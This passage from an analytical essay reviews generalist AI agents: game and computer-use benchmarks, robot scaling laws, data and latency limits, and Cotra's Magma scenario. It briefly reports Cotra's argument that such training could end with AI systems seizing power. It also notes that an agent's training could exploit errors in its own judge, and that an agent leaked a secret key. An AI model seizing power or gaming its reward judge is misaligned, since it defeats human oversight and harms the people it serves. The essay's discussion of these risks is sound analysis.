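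These tests don't show that continual learning is the main obstacle, because they don't compare it with other weaknesses. In Pokémon, Claude's notes were often poor, but it couldn't reach the last part of the game for months because it couldn't see a switch on the floor.

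## What the combined systems achieve on unfamiliar tasks

Claude's Pokémon runs showed that an agent needs perception, skill and memory at the same time, and that a weakness in one can keep the others from being useful. The best test of the proposal is therefore to run a system that combines all three on tasks outside its training.

### Gemini at the keyboard

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is probably the closest thing to a direct descendant of Gato. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Google's general-purpose model, to play seven commercial video games and act in three research simulators. The agent sees the same screen as a human player and gets no hidden information from the game. It writes text in a fixed format, which software converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements.

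Because the agent's actions are text, it can mix them with reasoning and conversation. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

People supplied most of the training data. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the instruction always came before the action. Because such recordings contain no reasoning, the researchers had the larger Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for a small number of them. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success.

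In its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. Those players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better when the limits were removed, especially in combat. Training on gameplay was essential. Without it, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, so a model that can describe a game well may still play it very badly.

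The model also lost some of its other abilities when it learned to play. Compared with the original model, it scored 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, though the drop in the science score seems too large for that description.

### First attempts at new games

The researchers kept two games out of training, Minecraft and ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. SIMA 1 managed only two of the 50 types of Minecraft task (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider), while SIMA 2 managed 26.

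For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent is approaching the performance of a first-time player, but warns that the comparison is limited because people failed mostly by running out of time, whereas the agent failed by exploring badly. The comparison also uses people's weakest performance, since they stopped being beginners after two or three tasks. SIMA 2 doesn't improve like that without further training.

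ASKA looks different from the training games and has its own menus, but it involves the same gathering, crafting and fighting. SIMA 2's success there fits earlier evidence that a skill can transfer to a new game if training covered it elsewhere. Games researcher Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded, and because playing in real time from the picture alone is "hard mode".

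### Practice without a teacher

SIMA 2 can also practise a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model generates tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The researchers then train the agent on these scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, the agent passed fewer than a quarter at first and eventually all of them, with a higher average score than experienced human players.

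That result deserves some suspicion, because the same Gemini judge provided both the training signal and the final scores, and training can exploit a judge's errors. But in a separate check, where a person told the agent step by step what to do in ASKA, the version that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

The agent repeated the exercise in worlds generated by Genie 3. After practising in city scenes, it also scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes. These tasks mainly involved finding the way to something.

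The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks, checking whether it has reached its goal, precise movements and complicated 3D scenes. Its memory is short because a longer context window would slow its reactions. In one experiment, Gemini Pro processed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 instructions and kept a written summary for its own use, which helped the two models build a campfire from a diagram.

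In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still presented SIMA 2 as its agent of this kind, but the practice worlds have advanced faster. On 27 October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion.

### Games without instructions

ASKA at least resembles other survival games. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, so that players can't rely on such resemblances. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what the goal is. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory, exploration and planning among the abilities the games require.

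The benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores agents by comparing the number of actions they use with the number people need, so an agent can finish a level and still score poorly. People can solve every game. About 500 members of the public played the games beforehand, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September in one harness and 99.9% in another, on games that the foundation has not made public.

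In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's notes were terse. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means it is carrying nothing. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the conversation when it gets long (compaction).

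| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns come from the same model, so the gap must come from the harness. This is good evidence that memory matters. An agent that has only its notes must work out again whatever it did not write down. ARC Prize also found that the Provider Adapter used about half as many tokens on games that both harnesses solved, which fits this explanation.

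The Provider Adapter both preserves reasoning and compacts the conversation, so it is harder to tell which of the two helped. For the bottom row, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. If that setting leaves little reasoning to preserve, most of the gain presumably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

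Better memory doesn't explain the whole rise since March. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes adding preserved reasoning and compaction to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Sol's official score in the Standard harness was 7.8%, and tripling that gives only about 23%. Astra evidently makes better use of what it remembers. Strands Agents, a vendor of agent software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own harness, but that is not an ARC Prize result.

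In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency even after AI systems could solve the games. It still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games are also a weak test of lasting memory, since an agent only has to remember what happened in the current game, which is far less than it would need to remember over months of work on a changing project.

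### Breakout again

General-purpose models look much weaker in ordinary browser games. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 of these games, including Tetris, Pac-Man and a Minecraft clone. It paused each game while the model was thinking and allowed 100 actions per task. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 21.2% of the tasks and made 41.9% of the possible progress. A student who had never played the games completed 55.3% of the tasks, and one who had practised completed 77.1%. The gap is large, although the human baselines are rough because only one person was tested at each level.

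The models did comparatively well in strategy and running games but badly in open-ended games and in some of the simplest ones, where they only had to press a key at the right moment. One of these simple games was Breakout, which a small network had learned to play well from scratch in 2013. A general model may correctly identify what Breakout requires but still put the paddle in the wrong place.

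After training only on the game 2048, Yang and colleagues' largest model made about the same progress in this suite as Gemini 3 Flash. On these tasks, a small amount of training in how to act can apparently compensate for much weaker general ability.

More memory didn't help much. When Ouyang and colleagues gave a Qwen model a record of its last two turns, its progress rose by 0.6 points when it could issue commands such as "jump" and fell by 1.6 points when it had to use the keyboard and mouse. Repeated runs vary by about half a point or more, so the gain may be due to chance. A short list of key presses is much less useful than a record of what the agent has worked out.

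Ouyang and colleagues also ran two Qwen models without pausing the games while the models thought, and both completed about 16% to 17% of the tasks. Those scores aren't comparable with the paused ones, because not pausing gave each run more playing time. All of these results date from April 2026, and newer models such as Astra may do considerably better.

### An hour and a half of office work

Computer work rarely requires fast reactions, but it takes much longer. The tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one of the 108 tasks, the agent must file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and looks up personal details in an old report. A new email that changes the claim may arrive halfway through, and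 the agent should ask the user about any inconsistencies.

The benchmark is scored both by the percentage of tasks an agent fully completes and by a partial score that gives credit for each checkpoint, of which there are about 27 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in June 2026, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 was close behind on partial score, with 49.5%, but fully completed only 13.0% of tasks.

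The partial score of 54.8% includes full marks for the 20.6% of tasks that the agent finished. On the remaining 79.4%, its average score was (54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4, or about 43%. Even that partial credit may not help the user much, since a claim with the wrong amount on it still has to be redone.

Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of the plotted models finished any task that takes people longer than 163 minutes. The agents could operate the software, but they failed because they lost track of requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. Less than 7% of their effort went into noticing and repairing mistakes.

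Some mistakes also did harm outside the task. One agent successfully uploaded a project but included a secret key that gave access to an online service. The June scores in *OSWorld 2.0* are probably out of date, because it tested models older than Astra, which OpenAI calls the world's best computer-use model.

### A dragon after 27 hours

In October 2026, a team of agents completed a much longer task, beating the game Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of Google's model into a random world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents shared a memory and could message each other. They divided up the work without being told to, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

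The Gemini 4 agents playing Minecraft had iron tools within 14 minutes and reached the dragon's dimension after about thirteen and a half hours. They spent the second half of the run on the final fight. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, the agents read 1.35 billion tokens, which cost $810 or $1,620 depending on which of Google's prices applies.

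This is impressive evidence that agents can pursue one goal for more than a day and recover from hundreds of failures. It is weaker evidence of how well they can play from the screen, because they controlled their characters by writing programs with Mineflayer, a library for Minecraft bots, and never had to aim a mouse. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana*, a Dominican news report, notes that the library also supplied structured information about the world, that the game was on its easy setting, and that this was a single run. Minecraft is also a familiar game, because so much has been written about it online.

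### Robots in other people's homes

A robot can't look up where objects are with a library like Mineflayer. In Kareer and colleagues' study, the robot failed most of its attempts to tidy a spice rack in a home that wasn't in its robot data. Adding human video of that home helped a good deal, but the home was then no longer entirely unfamiliar.

Those are a developer's own tests, and the robot had practised similar tasks elsewhere. RoboArena is more independent, but it ranks policies against each other, so a policy can rank first and still fail often. Togelius says the real world is "both harder and easier than video games", which is a fair reason not to predict a robot's success from SIMA 2's performance.

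### Where the agents succeed and fail

The scores in the table measure different things. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency and isn't a success rate.

| Task | Human baseline | Best result | Date | Had the agent seen similar tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 types of Minecraft task (SIMA 2) | 19% for first-time players, on 16 tasks | Success in 26 types | 2025 | Yes, in other games |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | People can solve every game | 62.7% | September 2026 | Possibly, since some games are public |
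| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | People can solve every game | 99.9% | September 2026 | Possibly, since some games are public |
| GameWorld, paused | 55.3% for a novice, 77.1% after practice | 21.2% | April 2026 | Probably, since many are famous games |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | Median of 1.6 hours per task | 20.6% | June 2026 | Probably, in shorter form |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Median of 1.6 hours per task | 54.8% | June 2026 | Probably, in shorter form |
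| Finishing Minecraft by writing programs | None | One win in 27 hours | October 2026 | Much is written about the game |
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | None | 32%, or 71% with human video | 2025 | Yes, in other places |

The models played GameWorld's games badly because they couldn't turn a picture into a well-timed movement. Turn-based games don't require this skill, and Mineflayer largely handled it for the Minecraft team. Thinking time doesn't explain the difference between the high and low scores, since GameWorld's games, like ARC-AGI-3's, didn't advance until the model acted.

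The office tasks need another explanation, since most of them don't require delicate timing. The obvious difference is that they give less feedback than ARC-AGI-3 and Minecraft. When a character falls into lava, it dies at once and the agent can rewrite its program, but an agent that overlooks an email while filling in a form gets no sign of the mistake and carries on. Better memory helps with such mistakes only if the agent notices what it needs to remember.

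A robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen has both problems, because it must move precisely from what its cameras show and may get no feedback if it puts the salt where the sugar goes.

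## How far data, compute and reaction time allow these agents to grow

De Freitas expected failures like these to shrink as the models grew. Testing this prediction requires several models of different sizes, trained the same way, and a way to extrapolate to sizes that nobody has built.

DeepMind trained Gato in three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same number of training tokens, the larger networks did clearly better on average across the training tasks. They also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new object shapes in simulated stacking. The largest network matched the expert after fine-tuning on ten demonstrations and beat it after 100 or 1,000.

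Three model sizes can show a trend but can't determine a scaling curve, especially when the largest model is only 15 times the size of the smallest. The averages also cover only tasks in the training data, so they don't show whether a larger Gato would have learned Boxing faster.

### A curve for agents

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, made a much more careful attempt. They used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online game in which two teams of four fight each other. Some of their networks were world models, which learned to predict the next image. Others were policies, which learned by behaviour cloning. One of the curves they fitted to the training loss L was

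L(N, D) = N_c / N^α + D_c / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the network trains on. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too little data. E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, because players don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If α were 0.3, for example, a network ten times larger would halve the first term and leave the other two alone.

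Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a given compute budget, a larger network must be trained on less data. The best network size grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^(1−a), where a = β / (α + β). The table shows the fitted values of a and what they imply for a developer with 100 times as much computing power.

| Network | a | Increase in network size | Increase in data |
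|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 10 times | 10 times |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 17 times | 5.8 times |
| Policy, 540 tokens per image | 0.32 | 4.4 times | 23 times |
| Policy, one vector per image | 0.66 | 21 times | 4.8 times |

The first row closely matches findings for language models. In the third row, extra data helps much more than extra network size, because the network learns little from each moment of play. Only 16 of every 556 tokens are actions, and a player may push the same stick forward to chase an enemy or to run away from one. Gato's training signal is similarly sparse.

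These values are less certain than their two decimal places imply. The third row comes from a different fitting method and from networks of at most 27 million parameters. The same method gives 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the fourth row. The first row has better support, because Pearce and colleagues used it to predict the result of a run with ten times the compute of any run in the fit. They then trained that network, which had 894 million parameters, and the result was close to the prediction.

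### What a lower loss says about success

A network with a low loss predicts recorded actions well, but it may not perform tasks well. Pearce and colleagues defend using loss as a stand-in for performance with data from earlier experiments on Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game. In every game, lower loss went with higher scores, and the correlation was stronger than −0.94. But those agents were copying skilled programs in simple games, with so much data that they never overfitted. For Gato, DeepMind found that loss on held-out data did not correlate well with scores on the held-out tasks, so it did not report that loss.

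The two findings are compatible. With plenty of fresh data, loss can predict success well at the task it measures, but it poorly predicts success at a new task the agent has learned from a few demonstrations.

Even on a single task, a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in success. If an agent must get n actions right in a row, with an average loss of L per action, it succeeds with a probability of about e^(−nL). This is why small gains at each step mattered so much for collecting logs in Minecraft. A developer who saw only the success rate might think the agent had suddenly gained a new ability.

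Average loss also gives easy actions as much weight as decisive ones. When ByteDance's researchers reduced the weight of repeated actions, Game-TARS became worse at predicting recorded actions overall but won more fights.

Scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. Hilton and colleagues (2023) had to convert each score into the minimum compute needed to reach it before they could get usable curves for reinforcement learning, according to a survey by Ma and colleagues.

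### The robot companies' results

The largest robot experiments come from companies, and the results in this part are their own claims. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning on a given task, the error in predicting movements follows

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of movement sequences in pretraining. The company doesn't give values for D_c or α in its announcement. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. This formula has no floor, so it can't hold indefinitely. The researchers behind *HumanScale* fitted a different curve to their human video, in which each doubling removes the same amount of error. The two curves look much alike over a short range, but they can differ a great deal when someone extrapolates them a thousandfold.

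Generalist AI also reports that networks with 1 billion parameters stopped improving during training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. If that is true of robot models in general, Gato was close to the size at which more robot data stops helping.

In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1 and compared three versions of its technology on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 trained from scratch, without pretraining, succeeded 19% of the time on average, pretrained GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining. The rise from 64% to 99% is weaker evidence for the effect of scale, because the company had also added reinforcement learning, new forms of human guidance and new ways of running the model, while its data had grown only from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000. The company acknowledges that other tasks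 did not reach 99%.

*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that Generalist AI's August release can learn a simple task from one demonstration without any change to its weights. The paper gives an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening jars, rising to 83% after ten small weight updates on five minutes of data. By contrast, prompting Gato made no significant difference in early tests on new environments. If independent tests confirm the new result, it will be better evidence for scaling than another point on a loss curve.

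Dyna Robotics (2026) makes the boldest claim about data in a press release. The company says that pretraining its Dyna-2 model on more human video raised success at high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%, with no change to the later training, and that the improvement has not levelled off at a million hours of video.

### A million times Gato's compute

Gato's training took a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens in all. With 1.18 billion parameters, that comes to

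6 × (1.18 × 10⁹) × (5.24 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. GPT-4 therefore took more than 5,000 times as much compute as Gato, and Grok 4 about 135,000 times as much.

Training a Gato 1,000 times larger on 1,000 times as much data would take 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations, about 190 times as many as GPT-4 and seven times as many as Grok 4. This would be very expensive, but not far beyond what AI companies already do.

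Growing size and data equally is the best split only if a is 0.5. With the value of 0.32 that Pearce and colleagues found for policies with many tokens per image, the best use of the same budget would be a network only 83 times larger than Gato, with about 98 billion parameters, and 12,000 times as much data, or 6.3 quadrillion tokens. This estimate is unreliable because it extends a curve from 27 million parameters to 98 billion. But if it is even roughly right, an agent like Gato would run short of data long before computing power.

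### How much video is there?

YouTube has said for years that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. That is about 260 million hours a year, or 2.6 billion over ten years. Most of it is useless to an agent, including people talking to a camera, still pictures set to music, and many copies and near-copies. Even among the gameplay videos selected for NitroGen, almost half the footage was unusable because the player was doing too little.

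If one hour of video in a hundred clearly shows someone doing something that an agent could learn, and no other video shows nearly the same thing, that leaves 26 million hours. The one-in-a-hundred share is a guess, and the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

The number of tokens depends on how finely the software divides up the video. The table uses Gemini's default of one frame a second at 70 tokens per frame, and Pearce and colleagues' finer setting of ten frames a second at 556 tokens per frame, including the actions.

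| Source | Hours | Tokens, coarse | Tokens, fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of YouTube uploads | 2.6 billion | 660 trillion | 53,000 trillion |
| One hour in a hundred of those | 26 million | 6.6 trillion | 530 trillion |
| Dyna-2's human video | 1 million | 0.25 trillion | 20 trillion |
| GEN-1's recordings | 500,000 | 0.13 trillion | 10 trillion |
| RT-1's robot recordings | 336 | 0.0001 trillion | 0.007 trillion |

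The last row amounts to only 14 days of recordings. The largest AI models, by comparison, train on tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*).

At the fine setting, the usable part of YouTube would provide just enough tokens for the Gato with 1,000 times the data, but only about a twelfth of what the data-heavy split requires. The fine setting produces 80 times as many tokens as the coarse one from the same video, but an agent doesn't learn 80 times as much, because most of the picture is the same a tenth of a second later. Text is much less repetitive, so an agent probably learns far less from a trillion tokens of video than from a trillion tokens of text. Video also leaves out forces and intentions, and the actions have to be inferred.

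### The 100,000-year data gap

Hours make a fairer comparison than tokens. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take a person a billion hours, or 114,000 years, to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortage of comparable data for robots the "100,000-year data gap". Dyna-2's million hours are a thousandth of that reading time, and the RT-1 recordings total two weeks.

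Simulation is one way to gather experience faster. Ten thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would produce a billion hours of experience in about 14 months. This works better for tasks that simulators model accurately, such as walking, than for handling cloth, food and anything else that bends or sticks. The experience is also only as varied as the scenes designers create.

Another way to collect data is to record people. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* describes several ways of doing this. Generalist AI sends people grippers that they wear like gloves while they fasten zip ties or open bags of chips. Human Archive puts head cameras on gig workers, and Rhoda AI uses public online video. In November 2025, Generalist AI was collecting 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, a billion hours would take 1,900 years,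 but half a million people could record that much in one working year. At $10 an hour, that would cost $10 billion, so for human recordings the gap is largely a matter of money. Finding enough different tasks for half a million people to do would be harder.

Goldberg favours collecting data from deployed robots, which conventional engineering can make useful before they have learned much. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 16 hours a day for 300 days a year would record a billion hours in about two years. Dyna Robotics says that its robots already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. But customers will pay for 100,000 robots only if the robots are already good, and a working robot repeats the same tasks. Generalist AI had one robot pack blocks 1,800 times in a row, and the last few hundred recordings can't have added much new information.

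Robots also may not need 100,000 years of data. That figure describes how much data developers use to train language models, not how much a robot needs to learn a task like folding a shirt. GEN-1 reportedly reached 99% on three simple tasks with 57 years of recordings. More varied work will need more data, but nobody has a curve for predicting how much.

### Twenty decisions a second

A company with enough data and computing power could train a much larger agent and still find it too slow to control a robot. DeepMind kept Gato at 1.18 billion parameters for this reason. The robot arm it controlled needed a new command every 50 milliseconds, and objects could move while the network was still calculating.

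Gato missed even that target by about 10 milliseconds when running on a graphics card fitted to the robot. It got that close only because the researchers had the network output all parts of a movement at once instead of one token at a time, and cut its context to a single step. The Gato that stacked blocks therefore had no memory of what it had just done, so the need for fast control limited its memory as well as its size.

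A chip has to read all of a network's weights from memory each time the network runs, which sets a lower limit on the time for each pass. With two bytes per weight and a good gaming card, which can read about a terabyte a second, that limit is about two milliseconds per billion weights.

| Parameters | Example | Shortest time per pass | Most passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 billion | Gato | 2.4 milliseconds | 424 |
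| 7 billion | Largest GEN-0 in the comparison | 14 milliseconds | 71 |
| 55 billion | Largest RT-2 | 110 milliseconds | 9 |
| 1.18 trillion | Gato, 1,000 times larger | 2.4 seconds | 0.4 |

Real systems such as Gato, at 60 milliseconds, are slower because they also have to process images and do the arithmetic. A large cluster can divide the weights among many chips, but then the robot depends on a network connection. RT-2 ran on a cluster and still produced only one to three actions a second.

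Engineers can partly get around this with action chunks. The network outputs several movements in one pass, and the robot carries them out while the network computes the next set. If a pass takes 0.2 seconds and the motors need 50 commands a second, each chunk must contain at least ten movements. The robot then moves smoothly but reacts late. If an egg slips just after the camera takes a picture, the slip first appears in the next picture, 0.2 seconds later, and the robot's movements change 0.2 seconds after that. An egg can fall almost 80 centimetres in those 0.4 seconds. Shorter chunks reduce the delay but require a faster network.

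Another solution is to pair a slow model with a fast one. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, described such a system, called Helix, in February 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A policy with 80 million parameters takes the latest interpretation and the current camera images, and controls the robot 200 times a second. The slow model could be much larger without slowing the robot's reactions, because the small policy responds when an egg slips. But the small policy must still be able to hold an egg, and enlarging the slow model doesn't give it that skill.

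Distilling a large, slow model into a small, fast one can transfer some of its abilities, and a small network can learn a fair number of skills by copying. DeepMind trained a 79-million-parameter version of Gato to copy expert agents on 50 tasks with a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded 96.6% of the time. Those tasks all used one arm and gave the network exact positions instead of pictures. If Generalist AI is right that networks with a billion parameters stop benefiting from more data, a small, fast model won't be able to learn everything a much larger one has learned about the physical world. Developers might then need a different small model for each kind of work, which would lose part of the advantage of a generalist.

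Much valuable work does not require fast reactions. An agent that files expense claims, for example, can use a trillion-parameter model in a distant data centre and take a minute over each click.

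## The argument that a scaled generalist agent would be transformative

Scientists do much of their work at a desk, where an agent also has time to think. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagined a company, Magma, that trains one large network, Alex, to do all of that work. She used the scenario to argue that this kind of training would probably end with AI systems seizing power from people unless developers took specific precautions. The scenario also describes in detail how a scaled generalist agent might transform the world.

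### How Magma trains Alex

Alex receives an image of a computer screen and outputs a keystroke or mouse movement. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data. Magma then trains it to imitate what a person would do after a given series of observations, perhaps using screen recordings and keystroke logs from Magma's own staff. After that, Alex can do roughly what people do at a computer.

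The last stage is reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Alex might earn reward for solving olympiad problems quickly, winning at StarCraft, writing efficient code, answering questions in a way human judges believe is truthful, or giving business advice that works when someone tries it. Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks", although some of the rewards are automatic.

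One episode of this training could cover a whole research project, from noticing an odd result to writing the paper, and could take millions of steps. Alex therefore has a database where it can store its internal states and look them up later. Magma wipes the database before each episode. Alex can also keep notes in ordinary documents. At every step, it chooses an action and predicts the next screen and the final reward. Making these predictions helps it learn how its actions lead to results.

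In 2022, Cotra thought that a team with a suitable network, enough computing power and enough money for human labour could start right away, because the plan needs no new technique. She assumes that the plan would succeed rather than arguing for it, and says the assumption is plausible enough to be worth exploring. She mainly expected slower progress, with more specialised models that learn over years of use.

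She does give a reason to expect broad ability. A model that predicts only newspaper wedding announcements can memorise them. A model that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately can't rely on memorising, which takes too much capacity, or on rough statistics, which make too many errors, so training pushes it towards general principles such as cause and effect. This fits what happened with language models, but it fits agents less well. Kang and colleagues' video generators copied the nearest training example at speeds outside the training range, and none of the game-playing agents learned a skill missing from all its data.

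### From one scientist to half a million

If Alex can do the work of one scientist, Magma can run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running a trained network takes about two. Suppose Magma trained Alex on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could process 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 900 billion a day. An eight-hour day of screen images is about two million tokens, so the chips could run roughly 450,000 copies. Cotra writes of hundreds of thousands or millions of copies.

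She also expects each copy to work much faster than a person. By her rough estimate, about 1,000 A100 chips, the standard at the time, could store as much information as a human brain and have enough computing power to use each weight about 100 times as often as the brain uses each synapse.

The copies would then speed up their own growth. They could design more efficient chips, earn money for Magma to spend on hardware, and find ways to make Alex cleverer or cheaper to run. Each improvement would add research capacity for finding the next. Cotra expected it to take more like two to five years than ten or more to get from millions of copies to technology that could support a galaxy-wide civilisation.

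Thinking faster helps less when the rest of the work can't be hurried. If 30% of a project's time goes on waiting for cells to grow or for a factory to make a part, doing everything else 100 times faster speeds up the project by

1 / (0.3 + 0.7 / 100) ≈ 3.3 times.

More copies of an agent can run more experiments in parallel, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster. Research on software and AI involves less of this waiting, which is one reason the feedback loop would probably start there. Even so, agents that tripled the pace of research across many fields could plausibly meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI if the speedup lasted long enough.

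### Learning from results

Alex depends heavily on people's recordings and judgements. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this dependence would limit an agent. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL. They argue that imitating people can produce competence but probably not superhuman ability in many important areas, that the most useful human data is running out, and that the data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet.

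The argument's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning while a program checked its work. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over years, act through computers and scientific instruments, and plan with a world model that the agents keep correcting. They argue that rewards should come from measured results, because human judges can't reward good ideas they don't appreciate. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, one network could turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and that network could be adjusted based on the user's later satisfaction. A little human feedback would then guide a lot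 of learning.

AlphaProof had a fast, exact checker, and few real goals have one. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an agent that works on global warming according to measured carbon dioxide. But the concentration in the air rises by only two or three parts per million a year because of what billions of people do, so the agent couldn't tell whether its own work had made any difference. They also suggest using simulated strength to reward an agent for discovering stronger materials, which is much more practical because the measurement is quick and depends on what the agent did.

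Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this idea. Its first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, according to a blog post, *Era of Experience* (2026).

### What Hassabis expects

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and recently became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The late end of his range has moved from about 2035 to 2029 in less than a year. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his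 private view may have changed less than his public forecasts.

凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk Hassabis gave in June, reports that he doubts models can reach AGI by improving themselves through text and code alone. He thinks intelligence has to understand the physical world, which is why DeepMind invests in video models. Genie 4 already combines language and video models. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* describes Gemini planning the steps of a scene and checking the frames while Genie generates them. The intended next step is to train agents inside such worlds.

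TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* cautions that an agent trained on wrong physics may get good at problems that exist only in the simulation. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, so an agent can use it to practise crossing a room but not a day's work.

Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve. His position is therefore close to de Freitas's broad notion of scale, and it has the same weakness, because he can still count continual learning as part of the plan even if it turns out to need a new principle.

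### Does an imitator have goals?

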